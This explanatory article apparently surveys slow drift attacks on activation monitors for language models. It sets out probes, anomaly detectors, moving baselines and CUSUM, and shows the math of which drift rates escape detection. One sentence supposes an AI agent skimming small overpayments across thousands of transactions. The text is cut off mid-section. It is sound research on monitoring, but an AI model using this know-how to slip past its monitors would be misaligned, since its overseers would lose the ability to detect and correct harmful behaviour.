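# Slow Drift Attacks on Activation Monitors and Anomaly Detectors

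## What is an activation monitor, and what counts as slow drift?

An activation monitor is a small classifier or statistical test that runs alongside a neural network. It checks the network's activations, the numbers computed on the way to its output, and raises an alarm when they look harmful or abnormal. Google and Anthropic have built such monitors to catch people seeking a language model's help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Most monitors compute a score and raise the alarm only when it exceeds a threshold. A slow drift attack tries to stay below that threshold by moving the network's internal state a little at a time, over many words, messages or rounds of training, so that no single step looks large. Whether such an attack can succeed depends on how the monitor computes its score and what the attacker can manipulate.

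### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and each layer of the network revises that list based on the tokens that came before. The list a layer produces for a token is called an activation. Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, *The Assistant Axis*, 2026). In the smaller Qwen3-8B, each activation has 4,096 entries (*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, 2026), so you can picture it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

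After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 1,000 activations at every layer. A monitor needs only a few of these. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes them from a single layer near the middle of the model. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the monitor, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute a second language model would need to read every conversation.

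### Probes and anomaly detectors

The commoner kind of monitor is the probe, a small classifier that scores one property, such as harmfulness. Its builders collect texts with the labels "harmful" and "harmless", record the activations, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b that separate the two groups. For a new activation h the score is

σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The sigmoid function σ then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against weapons-related requests, starts from this formula and applies it at every token, so a score is available while the model is still writing. Kramár and colleagues compare simple probes with more elaborate ones, and their findings informed the probes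 that Google now runs in Gemini.

A probe of this form measures movement only along the direction of w. If an activation changes by Δ and w·Δ is zero, the score does not change, however large Δ is.

An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm. It learns only what is normal and scores distance from that. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Take the mean μ of a set of normal activations, and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Then

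D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

The formula measures distance in units of ordinary variation. Suppose activations had two uncorrelated entries, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A move of 3 in the first entry gives a distance of 3, and the same move in the second gives 0.3.

This breadth makes a shift along any single direction harder to detect. If normal activations followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit in all 4,096 directions, a typical one would lie about 64 units from the mean (the square root of 4,096), give or take 0.7. A push of three standard deviations along one direction raises the typical distance to only about 64.07, an increase much smaller than the ordinary spread. A probe along that direction would measure the full three standard deviations.

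It is unclear how well such detectors work in practice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" one. They fitted detectors only on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard questions of both kinds. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance. One scoring rule, which also used the unlabelled test data, averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and many detectors were close to chance on the Llama model's non-arithmetic tasks. No detector worked across all models and tasks, even though the experimenters had planted the abnormalities and made no attempt to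 hide them from the detectors.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Both kinds of monitor produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and a higher threshold lowers it. To interpret this rate, we need to know whether a case is a single token or a whole answer. Suppose a probe gives a false alarm on 0.01% of harmless tokens. If the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 1,000-token answer is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%.

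Tokens in an answer are not independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives bounds that hold without assuming independence. For n chances of a false alarm, each with a false positive rate of p, the rate per answer lies between p and np, here between 0.01% and 10%. The low end applies if the false alarms are all concentrated in the same few answers. Some concentration is likely, because *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that give heavy weight to specialist vocabulary and so raise false alarms on it. A harmless chemistry lesson will contain a lot of this vocabulary, while most answers contain none.

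An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of 1,000-token answers would need a per-token false alarm rate of about one in 100,000, if token scores are independent. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the threshold must rise from about 3.7 to about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. Slow drift can go undetected in the gap between the mean and the threshold, and longer answers widen that gap, at least for a monitor that raises an alarm on any single high-scoring token. An operator can instead average scores over neighbouring tokens, as Anthropic's probes do, or require several high-scoring tokens in a row.

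Thresholds also transfer poorly to new cases. Gao set them for a 10% false alarm rate on AgentDojo, a test suite of attempts to hijack an AI agent through outside text, and measured rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on fresh cases. The test was small, but one monitor with a respectable AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases containing an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate. This is possible because AUROC depends only on how cases rank against one another, not on any threshold.

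Evaluations commonly score each response by its highest token score and compute AUROC from those maxima, which ignores the order of the scores. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows that randomly shuffling the token scores within every response leaves the AUROC unchanged. This is a serious omission for slow drift, because detecting it depends on the order in which scores arrive.

### Offsets and ramps

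Slow drift is a change spread over so many steps that each step is small compared with ordinary variation. To measure how speed affects detection, experiments should compare slow drift with an abrupt change of the same final size, completed in one step or a few. If the final sizes differ, we can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of size, because a small change is harder to detect than a large one at any speed.

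People use "slow" or "stealthy" for both an offset, which is a small constant shift that appears and then persists, and a ramp, which keeps growing. The two behave quite differently. If a score averages 0 on harmless tokens with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 3.72 gives the 0.01% false positive rate used above.

- An abrupt change lifts the average to 5 at once. About 90% of the tokens that follow exceed the threshold.
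- A ramp climbs by 0.005 per token and gets to the same 5 after 1,000 tokens. Each step is one two-hundredth of a standard deviation.
- An offset lifts the average by 0.5 and leaves it there. The share of tokens over the threshold rises from 0.01% to about 0.06%, and most answers of a few hundred tokens would still pass without an alarm.

The ramp and the offset are easy to confuse because, early on, each individual observation looks ordinary under both. The offset supplies the same faint evidence at each token, so catching it depends on whether a detector with memory, such as the cumulative-sum test CUSUM, can add up enough of that evidence. The ramp supplies more evidence with each token. In this example it passes the offset's 0.5 at token 100, and its average crosses the threshold at around token 744. An attacker can stop a ramp at 0.5, at which point it becomes an offset. Whether that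 helps the attacker depends on how far the activations must move before the model's behaviour turns harmful, which statistics alone can't determine.

"Drift" has another meaning in this literature. *Get my drift?* (2025) uses "task drift" to mean a model departing from its user's instructions after it reads a document containing hostile instructions. A simple linear classifier detects this almost perfectly from the difference between the model's activations before and after it processes the document, even for kinds of attack absent from the classifier's training data. This result concerns a single before-and-after difference, and task drift need not be slow.

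### Three clocks

Drift can happen over the tokens in an answer, the turns in a conversation, or the steps of training. The size and number of the changes differ greatly between these timescales, as does who can cause them.

The activation at each token of an answer depends on all the text so far. A user can therefore influence it through the prompt, and so can anyone who wrote a web page or document that the model reads. It will also change whenever the subject changes, even without an attack.

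A model's activations can drift over the turns of a conversation even when nobody is attacking it. Lu and colleagues identified a direction in activation space, the "Assistant Axis", that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character. They had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, and averaged the activations at each turn. The three models they studied stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing sessions, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) calls this gradual movement persona drift, and cites earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

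Much of this drift is the model responding to changes in the user's messages, rather than momentum. When Lu and colleagues tried to predict a model's position on the axis, the content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the change from one response to the next. In one of their case studies, ordinary how-to questions brought the activations back towards the assistant end.

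A conversation can also change what a direction represents. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B, and replayed conversations in which a model makes claims about its own consciousness or describes itself as a god. Answers to general science questions stayed on the correct side, but answers to questions about the conversation's topic swapped sides within a few turns, so that false ones scored as factual. This change was too fast to count as slow drift, and the direction measured factuality rather than harmfulness. Still, the finding undercuts an assumption behind every fixed probe, that a given score means the same thing at turn 10 as at turn 1.

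Drift also happens on a third timescale, across model updates. Companies fine-tune and compress their models after release, often without updating the monitor. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two models across twelve such updates. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small add-on to the weights. It fell that much in about 2% of cases after quantization, which stores the same weights at lower precision. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the activations but along a different direction.

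A probe can fail even if it still ranks prompts in the same order. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes and thresholds across 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058 in the main comparisons. This happens because an update that raises every score by the same amount preserves the ranking but pushes harmless prompts over the threshold. An update that lowers every score lets harmful prompts fall below the threshold, which is worse for safety and harder to notice. These studies compare a model before and after a complete update, so they show that innocent drift occurs between model updates but not how it builds up step by step.

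### Who can touch what

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers of generative AI by what they control: queries to the model, outside resources the model reads, training data, or the model's parameters. This scheme applies roughly as follows to a monitored model whose operator keeps the monitor separate.

| Party | Can change | Cannot change | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The messages, their order and their number | The weights, the probe, the threshold, or any activation except through text | Tokens, turns |
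| Author of an outside document | Text that the model reads while it works | The user's messages, the weights, the monitor | Tokens, turns |
| Supplier of training data | Some of the examples from which the model learns | The weights directly, or later conversations | Training steps |
| Someone with access to the weights | The parameters, and so the activations that any text produces | The monitor and its threshold | Training steps |
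| No one (innocent drift) | Topics, moods and routine updates shift activations anyway | | All three |

These rows can overlap. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through a public interface, which NIST counts as a form of control over the model, so a user may hold part of the power described in the fourth row. Some attackers can also influence the monitor. Shire and Kim consider one who contributes to the live traffic from which an operator readjusts the monitor, and another who supplies, or has inside access to, the stored harmless prompts that the operator uses to reset the threshold. Ordinary users can't change a fixed reference, which is a description of normal that the operator sets once, but a user who can only type messages may be able to shift a moving baseline, which keeps updating from recent observations.

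Attackers differ in knowledge as well as access. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing and can at most send queries, with many gradations between. Shire and Kim assume that their attackers know the probe, its layer and its threshold. This is the prudent assumption for slow drift, because an adaptive attacker, who knows the monitor and adjusts to it, also knows how far the monitor's score can rise without crossing the threshold. A user with that knowledge can still move the activations only through text, and there may be no text that moves them by the right amount and still gets a harmful answer.

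## Which monitors does gradual change affect, and which does it not?

Whether slow drift can get past a monitor depends mostly on what the monitor compares the current activation with. If it uses a description of normal activations that the operator set in advance, a change of a given size counts the same whether it took one step or a thousand. If it uses the previous step or a running average of recent steps, it measures something closer to the rate of change, which is very low during slow drift.

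Engineers who monitor factories and water networks face the same problem, and call any change in the distribution behind a stream of data "concept drift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) sorts detectors by their reference window, the stretch of data that stands for normal. The window can stay fixed, grow as data arrive, or slide forward with the data. The paper also separates incremental drift, in which the distribution itself moves smoothly, from gradual drift, in which each observation comes from either the old distribution or the new one and the new one becomes more common. A threshold on single tokens can catch gradual drift at the first token from the new distribution, because that token differs from normal by the full amount. Incremental drift might stay below the threshold.

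### Fixed references

Most published activation monitors have a fixed reference. A linear probe's weights don't change after it is built, so its score depends only on the current activation. Anomaly detectors can also have a fixed reference. In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) fitted several detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, to the internal states of two Llama models during harmless behaviour, then scored new cases by how poorly they matched those states. The combined detectors were 96% accurate at identifying harmful outputs set off by a hidden trigger phrase.

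Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1, the alarm threshold is 3, and a ramp raises the average score by 0.1 per step. The average reaches the threshold at step 30. A ramp ten times slower reaches the same threshold at step 300.

Noise makes the alarm go off earlier. If readings are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of at least one alarm passes 50% at step 19 and 99% by step 30. A slower ramp can hurt the attacker because it produces more readings at each height, and each reading is another chance of an alarm. At 0.01 per step, the first alarm would typically come after the score had moved a little under one standard deviation, compared with nearly two at 0.1 per step. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real effect is weaker, but it still favours the defender. A fixed threshold can still miss a ramp that stops early and becomes a small offset.

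Harmless change also sets off monitors that use a fixed reference. The false positive rate of Shire and Kim's frozen probes, for example, rose from about 1% to 15% after one model update. The problem is worse for anomaly detectors. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to safe text and then added two kinds of harmless text that were not in the fitting data. The AUROC of one detector ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six language models. A value below 0.5 means that harmless text tended to score as more abnormal than unsafe text. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96, but an operator without such labels will be tempted to keep updating the reference to match recent traffic instead.

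### Comparisons with the recent past

The simplest way to do this is with a moving-reference detector, described in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in online shopping data. The detector compares the latest window of observations with the window just before it, then slides both forward. In the extreme case where each window holds a single step, the average difference between windows on the ramp above stays at 0.1, while noise gives the difference between two independent readings a standard deviation of about 1.4. The score can therefore move 100 standard deviations over 1,000 steps without the monitor measuring anything unusual.

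Longer windows make gradual drift much easier to detect. Averages over two neighbouring windows of W readings differ by 0.1 × W on this ramp, and the standard deviation of that difference falls to √(2/W). With 10 readings per window, the difference is 2.2 standard deviations from zero, and with 20 it is 6.3. A ramp ten times slower needs windows only 4.6 times longer to be equally detectable. However, longer windows respond more slowly to sudden change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) warns that large windows may miss rapid drifts and small ones gradual drifts. One solution is to run several window lengths at once. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) mentions detectors that do so, but notes that the vast majority leave window size as a setting for the user.

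Sliding windows can detect ramps in principle. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes each kind of reference would miss even with unlimited data and no sampling error. Two sliding windows of equal length miss patterns that repeat in step with the window. Fixed and growing references miss other changes, but none of the three misses a steady ramp under these conditions. When a sliding window does miss a ramp, the cause is noise and the threshold that noise makes necessary.

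These blind spots can be useful. Hinder and colleagues tested a detector on a water network, where demand follows a weekly cycle. When they compared one-day windows, the detector flagged weekends. With one-week windows, it mainly flagged the leak they wanted to find. They also show that two detectors used together miss only the changes that both would miss on their own. This is a good reason to run a fixed reference alongside a sliding one, because a sliding comparison can catch a ramp only while the values are still changing. Soon after the ramp ends, both windows contain the new values.

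The task-drift classifier in *Get my drift?* also uses a recent reference, the activation just before the model reads an outside document. But it measures the change over the whole document, so a change spread across the document's tokens should count in full. With several documents, taking a new "before" reading for each one measures only that document's contribution, while keeping the reading from the start of the session measures the total.

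### Moving baselines and their lag

A moving baseline usually takes the form of an exponentially weighted average. After each reading x, the baseline B moves a fixed fraction of the way towards it:

new B = B + λ(x − B),

where λ is the update rate. The monitor's score is the gap x − B. When a ramp begins, the baseline falls behind and the gap widens. A wider gap makes the baseline move faster, until it climbs as quickly as the ramp does. From then on λ × gap = slope, so

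gap = slope / λ.

With a slope of 0.1 and an update rate of 0.05, the gap settles at 2. *Computing System Congestion Management Using Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* (2019) gives the lag as slope × (1 − λ)/λ, which is 1.9 here. The result is smaller because the paper measures the gap just after each update instead of just before. The table compares this baseline with other references on the same ramp, without noise.

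| Reference | Score at step 30 | Score at step 1,000 | Crosses a threshold of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3.0 | 100 | At step 30 |
| Average of all earlier steps | 1.5 | 50 | At step 60 |
| Moving baseline, update rate 0.05 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Never |
| Previous step | 0.1 | 0.1 | Never |

With a moving baseline, a ramp eventually trips the alarm if it moves faster than the threshold times the update rate, here 0.15 per step. A slower ramp can continue indefinitely without tripping the alarm, however far it goes.

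Noisy readings will sometimes trigger the alarm, so "never" is too strong. If readings scatter around the ramp with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of them will exceed 3 once the lag has settled at 2, compared with 0.15% in normal operation. Anyone counting alarms would notice that hundredfold increase. But at a slope of 0.01, the lag is only 0.2 and the alarm rate rises from 0.15% to 0.28%. Over 1,000 steps, the score moves by 10 standard deviations and triggers roughly three alarms instead of the usual one or two.

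Some monitors move the threshold instead of the baseline. They raise it after each alarm and lower it slightly after each quiet reading, so that the alarm rate stays near a target α. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves an exact result for this design. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, a ramp of slope c changes the long-run alarm rate from α to

α + c/η,

where η sets how far the threshold moves at each update. The reason is the same as for the lag. To keep up with the ramp the threshold must rise by c per step on average, and it rises only through extra alarms. Take a target of 1%, η of 0.1 and a slope of 0.0005. The alarm rate goes to 1.5% and stays there, and after 20,000 readings the score has moved by 10 standard deviations. The formula holds until the slope reaches η(1 − α), or 0.099 in this case, where every reading raises an alarm.

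The operator can use the same mathematics to find the drift. The distance the threshold has moved equals η times the number of alarms above target. In normal operation the threshold stays in a narrow band, so the alarm rate over a long window settles towards its target much faster than it would if alarms were independent. *The Price of Self-Calibration* concludes that halving the speed of a fault only doubles the observation time needed to find it. That helps only if someone checks windows that long. A simpler precaution would be to record the threshold and compare it with its original value, which restores a fixed reference.

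A monitor can also stop updating its baseline when something looks wrong. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026), which concerns statistical models that learn from a stream, compares a fast and a slow average of the model's squared errors. If drift outlasts the slow average's memory, both averages settle at the same level and the warning disappears. The paper's remedy is to freeze the slow average whenever the fast one differs from it by more than a small margin. Applied to an activation score, this would reduce how fast an attacker could drift undetected, but sufficiently slow drift would still escape. With update rates of 0.2 and 0.01 and a margin of 0.5, a ramp slower than about 0.005 per step would never separate the averages enough to trigger the freeze.

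### Dilution in many dimensions

The Mahalanobis distance is insensitive to a shift along a single direction. This insensitivity, called dilution, is separate from drift, though the two are easy to confuse. If normal activations follow a bell curve in each of 5,000 independent directions, the squared distance has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 100. A shift of 10 standard deviations along one direction adds 10², or 100, to the squared distance, which is only one of its standard deviations.

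This problem does not depend on the speed of the change. With the alarm set three standard deviations above the mean, at 5,300, a sudden jump of 10 along one direction would raise an alarm on only about 2.5% of readings. With a ramp of 0.1 per step, the average score does cross the threshold, but at step 173 instead of step 30. Evaluators can test whether slowness caused a miss by delivering the same total shift in a single step. If the detector misses that too, slowness was not the cause.

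Statisticians have long studied this trade-off. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) examines how to tell whether any of p noisy quantities has shifted. When only one has, a test that sums the squares needs it to shift by about p^(1/4) standard deviations, while a test that looks at the largest value needs only about √(2 log p). For 5,000 quantities, these formulas give 8.4 and 4.1, though they describe how the required shift grows with p and are not exact cut-offs. Summing works better when the shift is spread thinly. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in each of 5,000 directions adds 200 to the squared distance, which is two standard deviations of that score, but checking the directions one by one would reveal almost nothing.

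Dilution also occurs in real networks. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) fitted the distance to an image classifier's internal features on one collection of photographs, then tested whether it could distinguish photographs from a similar collection. The two collections differed clearly in the 120 directions of greatest variance and hardly at all in the rest, but the rest contributed so much to the total distance that the AUROC was only 0.75. Subtracting a second distance, measured from all the training images regardless of class, cancelled much of the uninformative part and raised the AUROC to 0.81. In a simulation with a single informative direction, the same correction raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.00. The correction often made little difference for large pretrained models fine-tuned on the task.

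For language models, Chen and colleagues compared a probe with Mahalanobis distance on the last token of each response. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught 88% to 96% of unsafe responses, depending on the model, while Mahalanobis distance caught 26% to 64%. Dilution doesn't explain all of that gap, because one of their own detectors, which uses a small set of relevant features, still caught only 62% on average across the five larger models, compared with 48% for Mahalanobis distance and 94% for the probe. Reducing the number of dimensions may therefore close some of the gap, but the probe's bigger advantage seems to come from training on labelled examples of harm.

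Real activations also don't vary equally in 5,000 independent directions. When Chen and colleagues re-expressed safe activations from three models as 16,384 features, between 43 and 78 directions accounted for 90% of the variance. Within clusters of similar texts, about 20 directions were typically enough. This doesn't help the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which rescales every direction to the same variance and so gives a nearly constant direction as much weight as any other. A detector benefits only if it discards the nearly constant directions, and then it can't detect a shift along them. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) discards the most, reducing each prompt to the angle between its last activation and the one direction in which safe prompts vary most, so its detector misses any change that doesn't alter this angle.

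Dilution matters less when harm changes many directions at once. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis distance fitted only to safe text separates safe from toxic text well. Johnston and colleagues found that their anomaly detectors did best on tasks where a linear boundary could separate normal from abnormal activations, and that larger departures in behaviour were generally easier to detect. Almost any detector can catch a large, broad change, so the worrying case is a narrow change that still has a large effect on the model's behaviour.

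### The end-state objection

There is a strong argument that slow drift is not much of a threat. However gradually an attacker proceeds, the model must eventually produce something harmful, and its activations at that point should look harmful. A fixed probe can score those activations regardless of how the conversation got there, so slow drift would only delay detection.

Liu, He and colleagues give good evidence for this in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. They trained small probes on the activation of the prompt's last token at every layer, and these separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model generated any output. The same activation was enough for multi-turn prompts. A detector that combined several layers stayed above 94% accuracy under adversarial attack. They also found that many successful jailbreaks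 (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) left a clear sign of harm in the middle layers, which later layers then overrode. In those cases the model complied, but a probe at the right layer could still have flagged the request.

I expect this argument usually holds when a single answer causes the harm and a fixed probe detects that kind of harm.

The monitor fails if the harm happens below its threshold, if the harm is the sum of many small effects, or if its reference has moved.

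Harm can stay below the threshold without an exotic attack, because operators choose the threshold by how many false alarms they can tolerate, and harm may begin below it. The probes that Chen and colleagues tested missed between 4% and 12% of unsafe responses at a 5% false positive rate, and would miss more at a stricter rate. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) analyses a slow attack from control engineering, in which a bias in sensor readings passes for noise and gradually pushes a physical system into an unsafe state while the alarm rate stays at its usual level. The comparison with language models is loose, because that attacker controls the readings the detector relies on, while a user who can only type messages has much less control over activations.

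Small effects can also add up outside the model. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) describes falsified satellite positions that lead a vehicle away from its true path a little at a time, until the total error is large. A language-model equivalent might be an agent that handles 10,000 payments and overpays one account by a dollar each time. The agent could lose $10,000 this way without any single payment involving an activation that looks harmful. Here the end state is in the bank balance, so the operator has to check the balance as well as the activations.

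A moving baseline follows the drift by design, and an attacker who supplies some of the data it learns from may be able to steer it, which is a form of poisoning. A fixed reference can also go out of date, even if nobody changes it. An activation depends on all the text that came before it, so a slow route and a fast one may end at activations that the probe scores differently, contrary to what the objection assumes. The factuality direction that Lampinen and colleagues fitted became misleading in this way within a few turns. Finding out whether harmfulness probes do too will take experiments with labelled examples from late in long conversations.

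## How small a persistent change can a detector with memory find?

A threshold applied to each token separately discards most of the evidence of a small, lasting shift. For example, a threshold of 3.72 standard deviations gives one false alarm per 10,000 harmless tokens, but takes about 1,550 tokens to detect an offset of 0.5 standard deviations. A detector that adds up evidence across tokens can find the same offset in about 50 tokens, with no more false alarms.

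The standard detector of this kind is CUSUM, which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge proposed in 1954 for quality control. Under certain assumptions, no detector performs better, so an attacker who can evade CUSUM can also evade any other detector.

### How CUSUM adds up evidence

CUSUM needs two distributions: f₀ for harmless readings, and f₁ for readings after the change. For each new reading x it computes the log-likelihood ratio

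Z = log(f₁(x) / f₀(x)),

which is positive if x is likelier after the change than before it. Suppose harmless readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the change raises the mean by μ. Then Z = μ(x − μ/2), so any reading above half the shift counts as evidence of a change, and any reading below it counts against.

The detector keeps a running total W, which starts at zero:

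new W = max(0, W + Z).

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a chosen level h. The tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that Z averages less than zero before the change and more than zero after it, so the total tends to fall and then rise. Without the reset at zero, and with μ = 1, the total would be about −5,000 after 10,000 harmless readings, and it would take another 10,000 readings after the change to climb back to zero. With the reset, W is the largest sum of Z over any stretch of readings that ends now, so the detector works even when the start of the change is unknown.

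*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) gives a simulated example of 19 readings in which the mean rises by about one standard deviation after the tenth. A CUSUM with μ = 1 processes the readings around the change as follows.

| Reading | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | −0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
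| Z = x − 0.5 | −1.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| W | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

With an alarm level of 5, CUSUM raises an alarm at reading 16, the sixth after the change. A threshold of 3.09 on single readings raises no alarm, because the largest of the 19 readings is 2.6.

### The shortest possible delay

Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. To compare detectors fairly, statisticians fix the average time to a false alarm, γ, and compare detection delays. Even then, no single detector has the shortest delay for every time the change could start (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025, *Change, dependence, and discovery*).

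In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging each detector by its worst case. Write T for the time of the alarm and ν for the time of the first changed reading. Lorden's criterion is to minimise

the largest value, over every ν and every possible history before ν, of E[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | history],

among detectors whose average time to a false alarm is at least γ. The superscript + counts an alarm before the change as zero delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls this the first minimax theory of change detection, meaning the first to minimise the worst case. It suits security well, because it assumes that the attacker starts at the best possible moment. Against CUSUM, that moment is when W is zero, since any higher value gives the detector a head start.

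Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the best possible worst-case delay when γ is large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it achieves the best exactly, for every γ of at least 1. Both results assume independent readings and known distributions before and after the change. For large γ, the delay is approximately

log γ / D(f₁‖f₀), where D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence per reading after the change. It equals μ²/2 when the mean shifts by μ standard deviations.

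Halving the shift makes the delay four times as long. Reducing false alarms adds much less delay. At μ = 1, making them ten times rarer adds log 10 / 0.5, or about 4.6 readings.

### Weighted averages as detectors

An exponentially weighted average can also serve as a detector with memory. The average is then the score instead of the baseline, and the detector compares it with a fixed target.

With an update rate of λ, the standard deviation of the average settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of a single reading, or 0.38 times for λ = 0.25. Lucas and Saccucci set the alarm limits at three standard deviations of the average, which gives a mean of 500 readings between false alarms. With these limits, a shift of one standard deviation of a single reading is detected after a mean of 10.9 readings, compared with 54.6 for a threshold on single readings with the same false alarm rate.

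A smaller λ gives the average a longer memory, so it finds small shifts sooner but large ones later. An average with λ = 0.03 takes 77 readings to find a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, one with λ = 0.25 takes 170, and a single-reading threshold takes 374. For a shift of three standard deviations, they take 4.0, 2.3 and 2.2 readings respectively.

*Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart* (2013) cites the view that the weighted average is a compromise between CUSUM and a chart with no memory. Lucas and Saccucci found its delays similar to CUSUM's. Srivastava and Wu (1993), in *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, found it less efficient than CUSUM when false alarms are rare, as they must be for a monitor reading millions of conversations. Another disadvantage is that the average may be well below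 its target when the change begins, whereas CUSUM never starts below zero.

Both detectors respond poorly to shifts much smaller than the one they are tuned for. The weighted average settles around μ, so if μ is far below the alarm limit, waiting longer won't bring the average closer to the limit. For a CUSUM tuned to a shift of δ, any shift smaller than δ/2 leaves the average Z negative, so W keeps falling back to zero and only a chance run of high readings can trigger the alarm.

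### An attacker who knows the false alarm rate

The classical formula assumes that the size of the change stays fixed while γ grows. An adaptive attacker who knows γ can choose a change small enough that the formula fails. With γ = 10,000 and μ = 0.01, it predicts a delay of 184,000 readings. That can't be right, because the detector raises an alarm every 10,000 readings on average even if nothing changes.

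Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, worked out what happens instead. They model the readings as Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a sum of independent random steps, and let μ shrink as γ grows. The outcome depends on γμ²:

- If γμ² grows without limit, the delay is approximately (2/μ²) log(γμ²), which is much shorter than γ.
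- If γμ² settles at a constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ. At μ = 1/√γ the fraction is 56%.
- If γμ² shrinks to zero, the delay approaches γ itself, so a real alarm comes no sooner than a false one.

They call the attacker covert in the second and third cases, where the delay grows in proportion to γ.

The critical size of 1/√γ follows from how quickly an offset and noise accumulate. Over n readings, an offset of μ adds nμ to their sum, while noise spreads the sum by about √n, so the offset shifts the sum by about μ√n standard deviations. Noise alone triggers the detector after about γ readings, so if μ√γ is well below 1, noise will usually trigger the detector before the offset does.

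*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, January 2026) extends the same researchers' result to separate, independent readings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces μ²/2, and the boundary stays the same, so the attacker is covert if γ times the divergence stays bounded. The researchers confirmed the required conditions for normally distributed readings whose mean or variance changes, and for exponentially distributed readings whose mean changes.

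These theorems are about a detector tuned to the exact size of the attacker's shift, so no other way of processing the same readings would do better by Lorden's criterion.

### An example with 10,000 readings between false alarms

A covert attacker gains time, but each reading moves only slightly. Ramtin and colleagues therefore also measure total damage, the size of the shift multiplied by the delay. For Brownian motion, the exact formulas are

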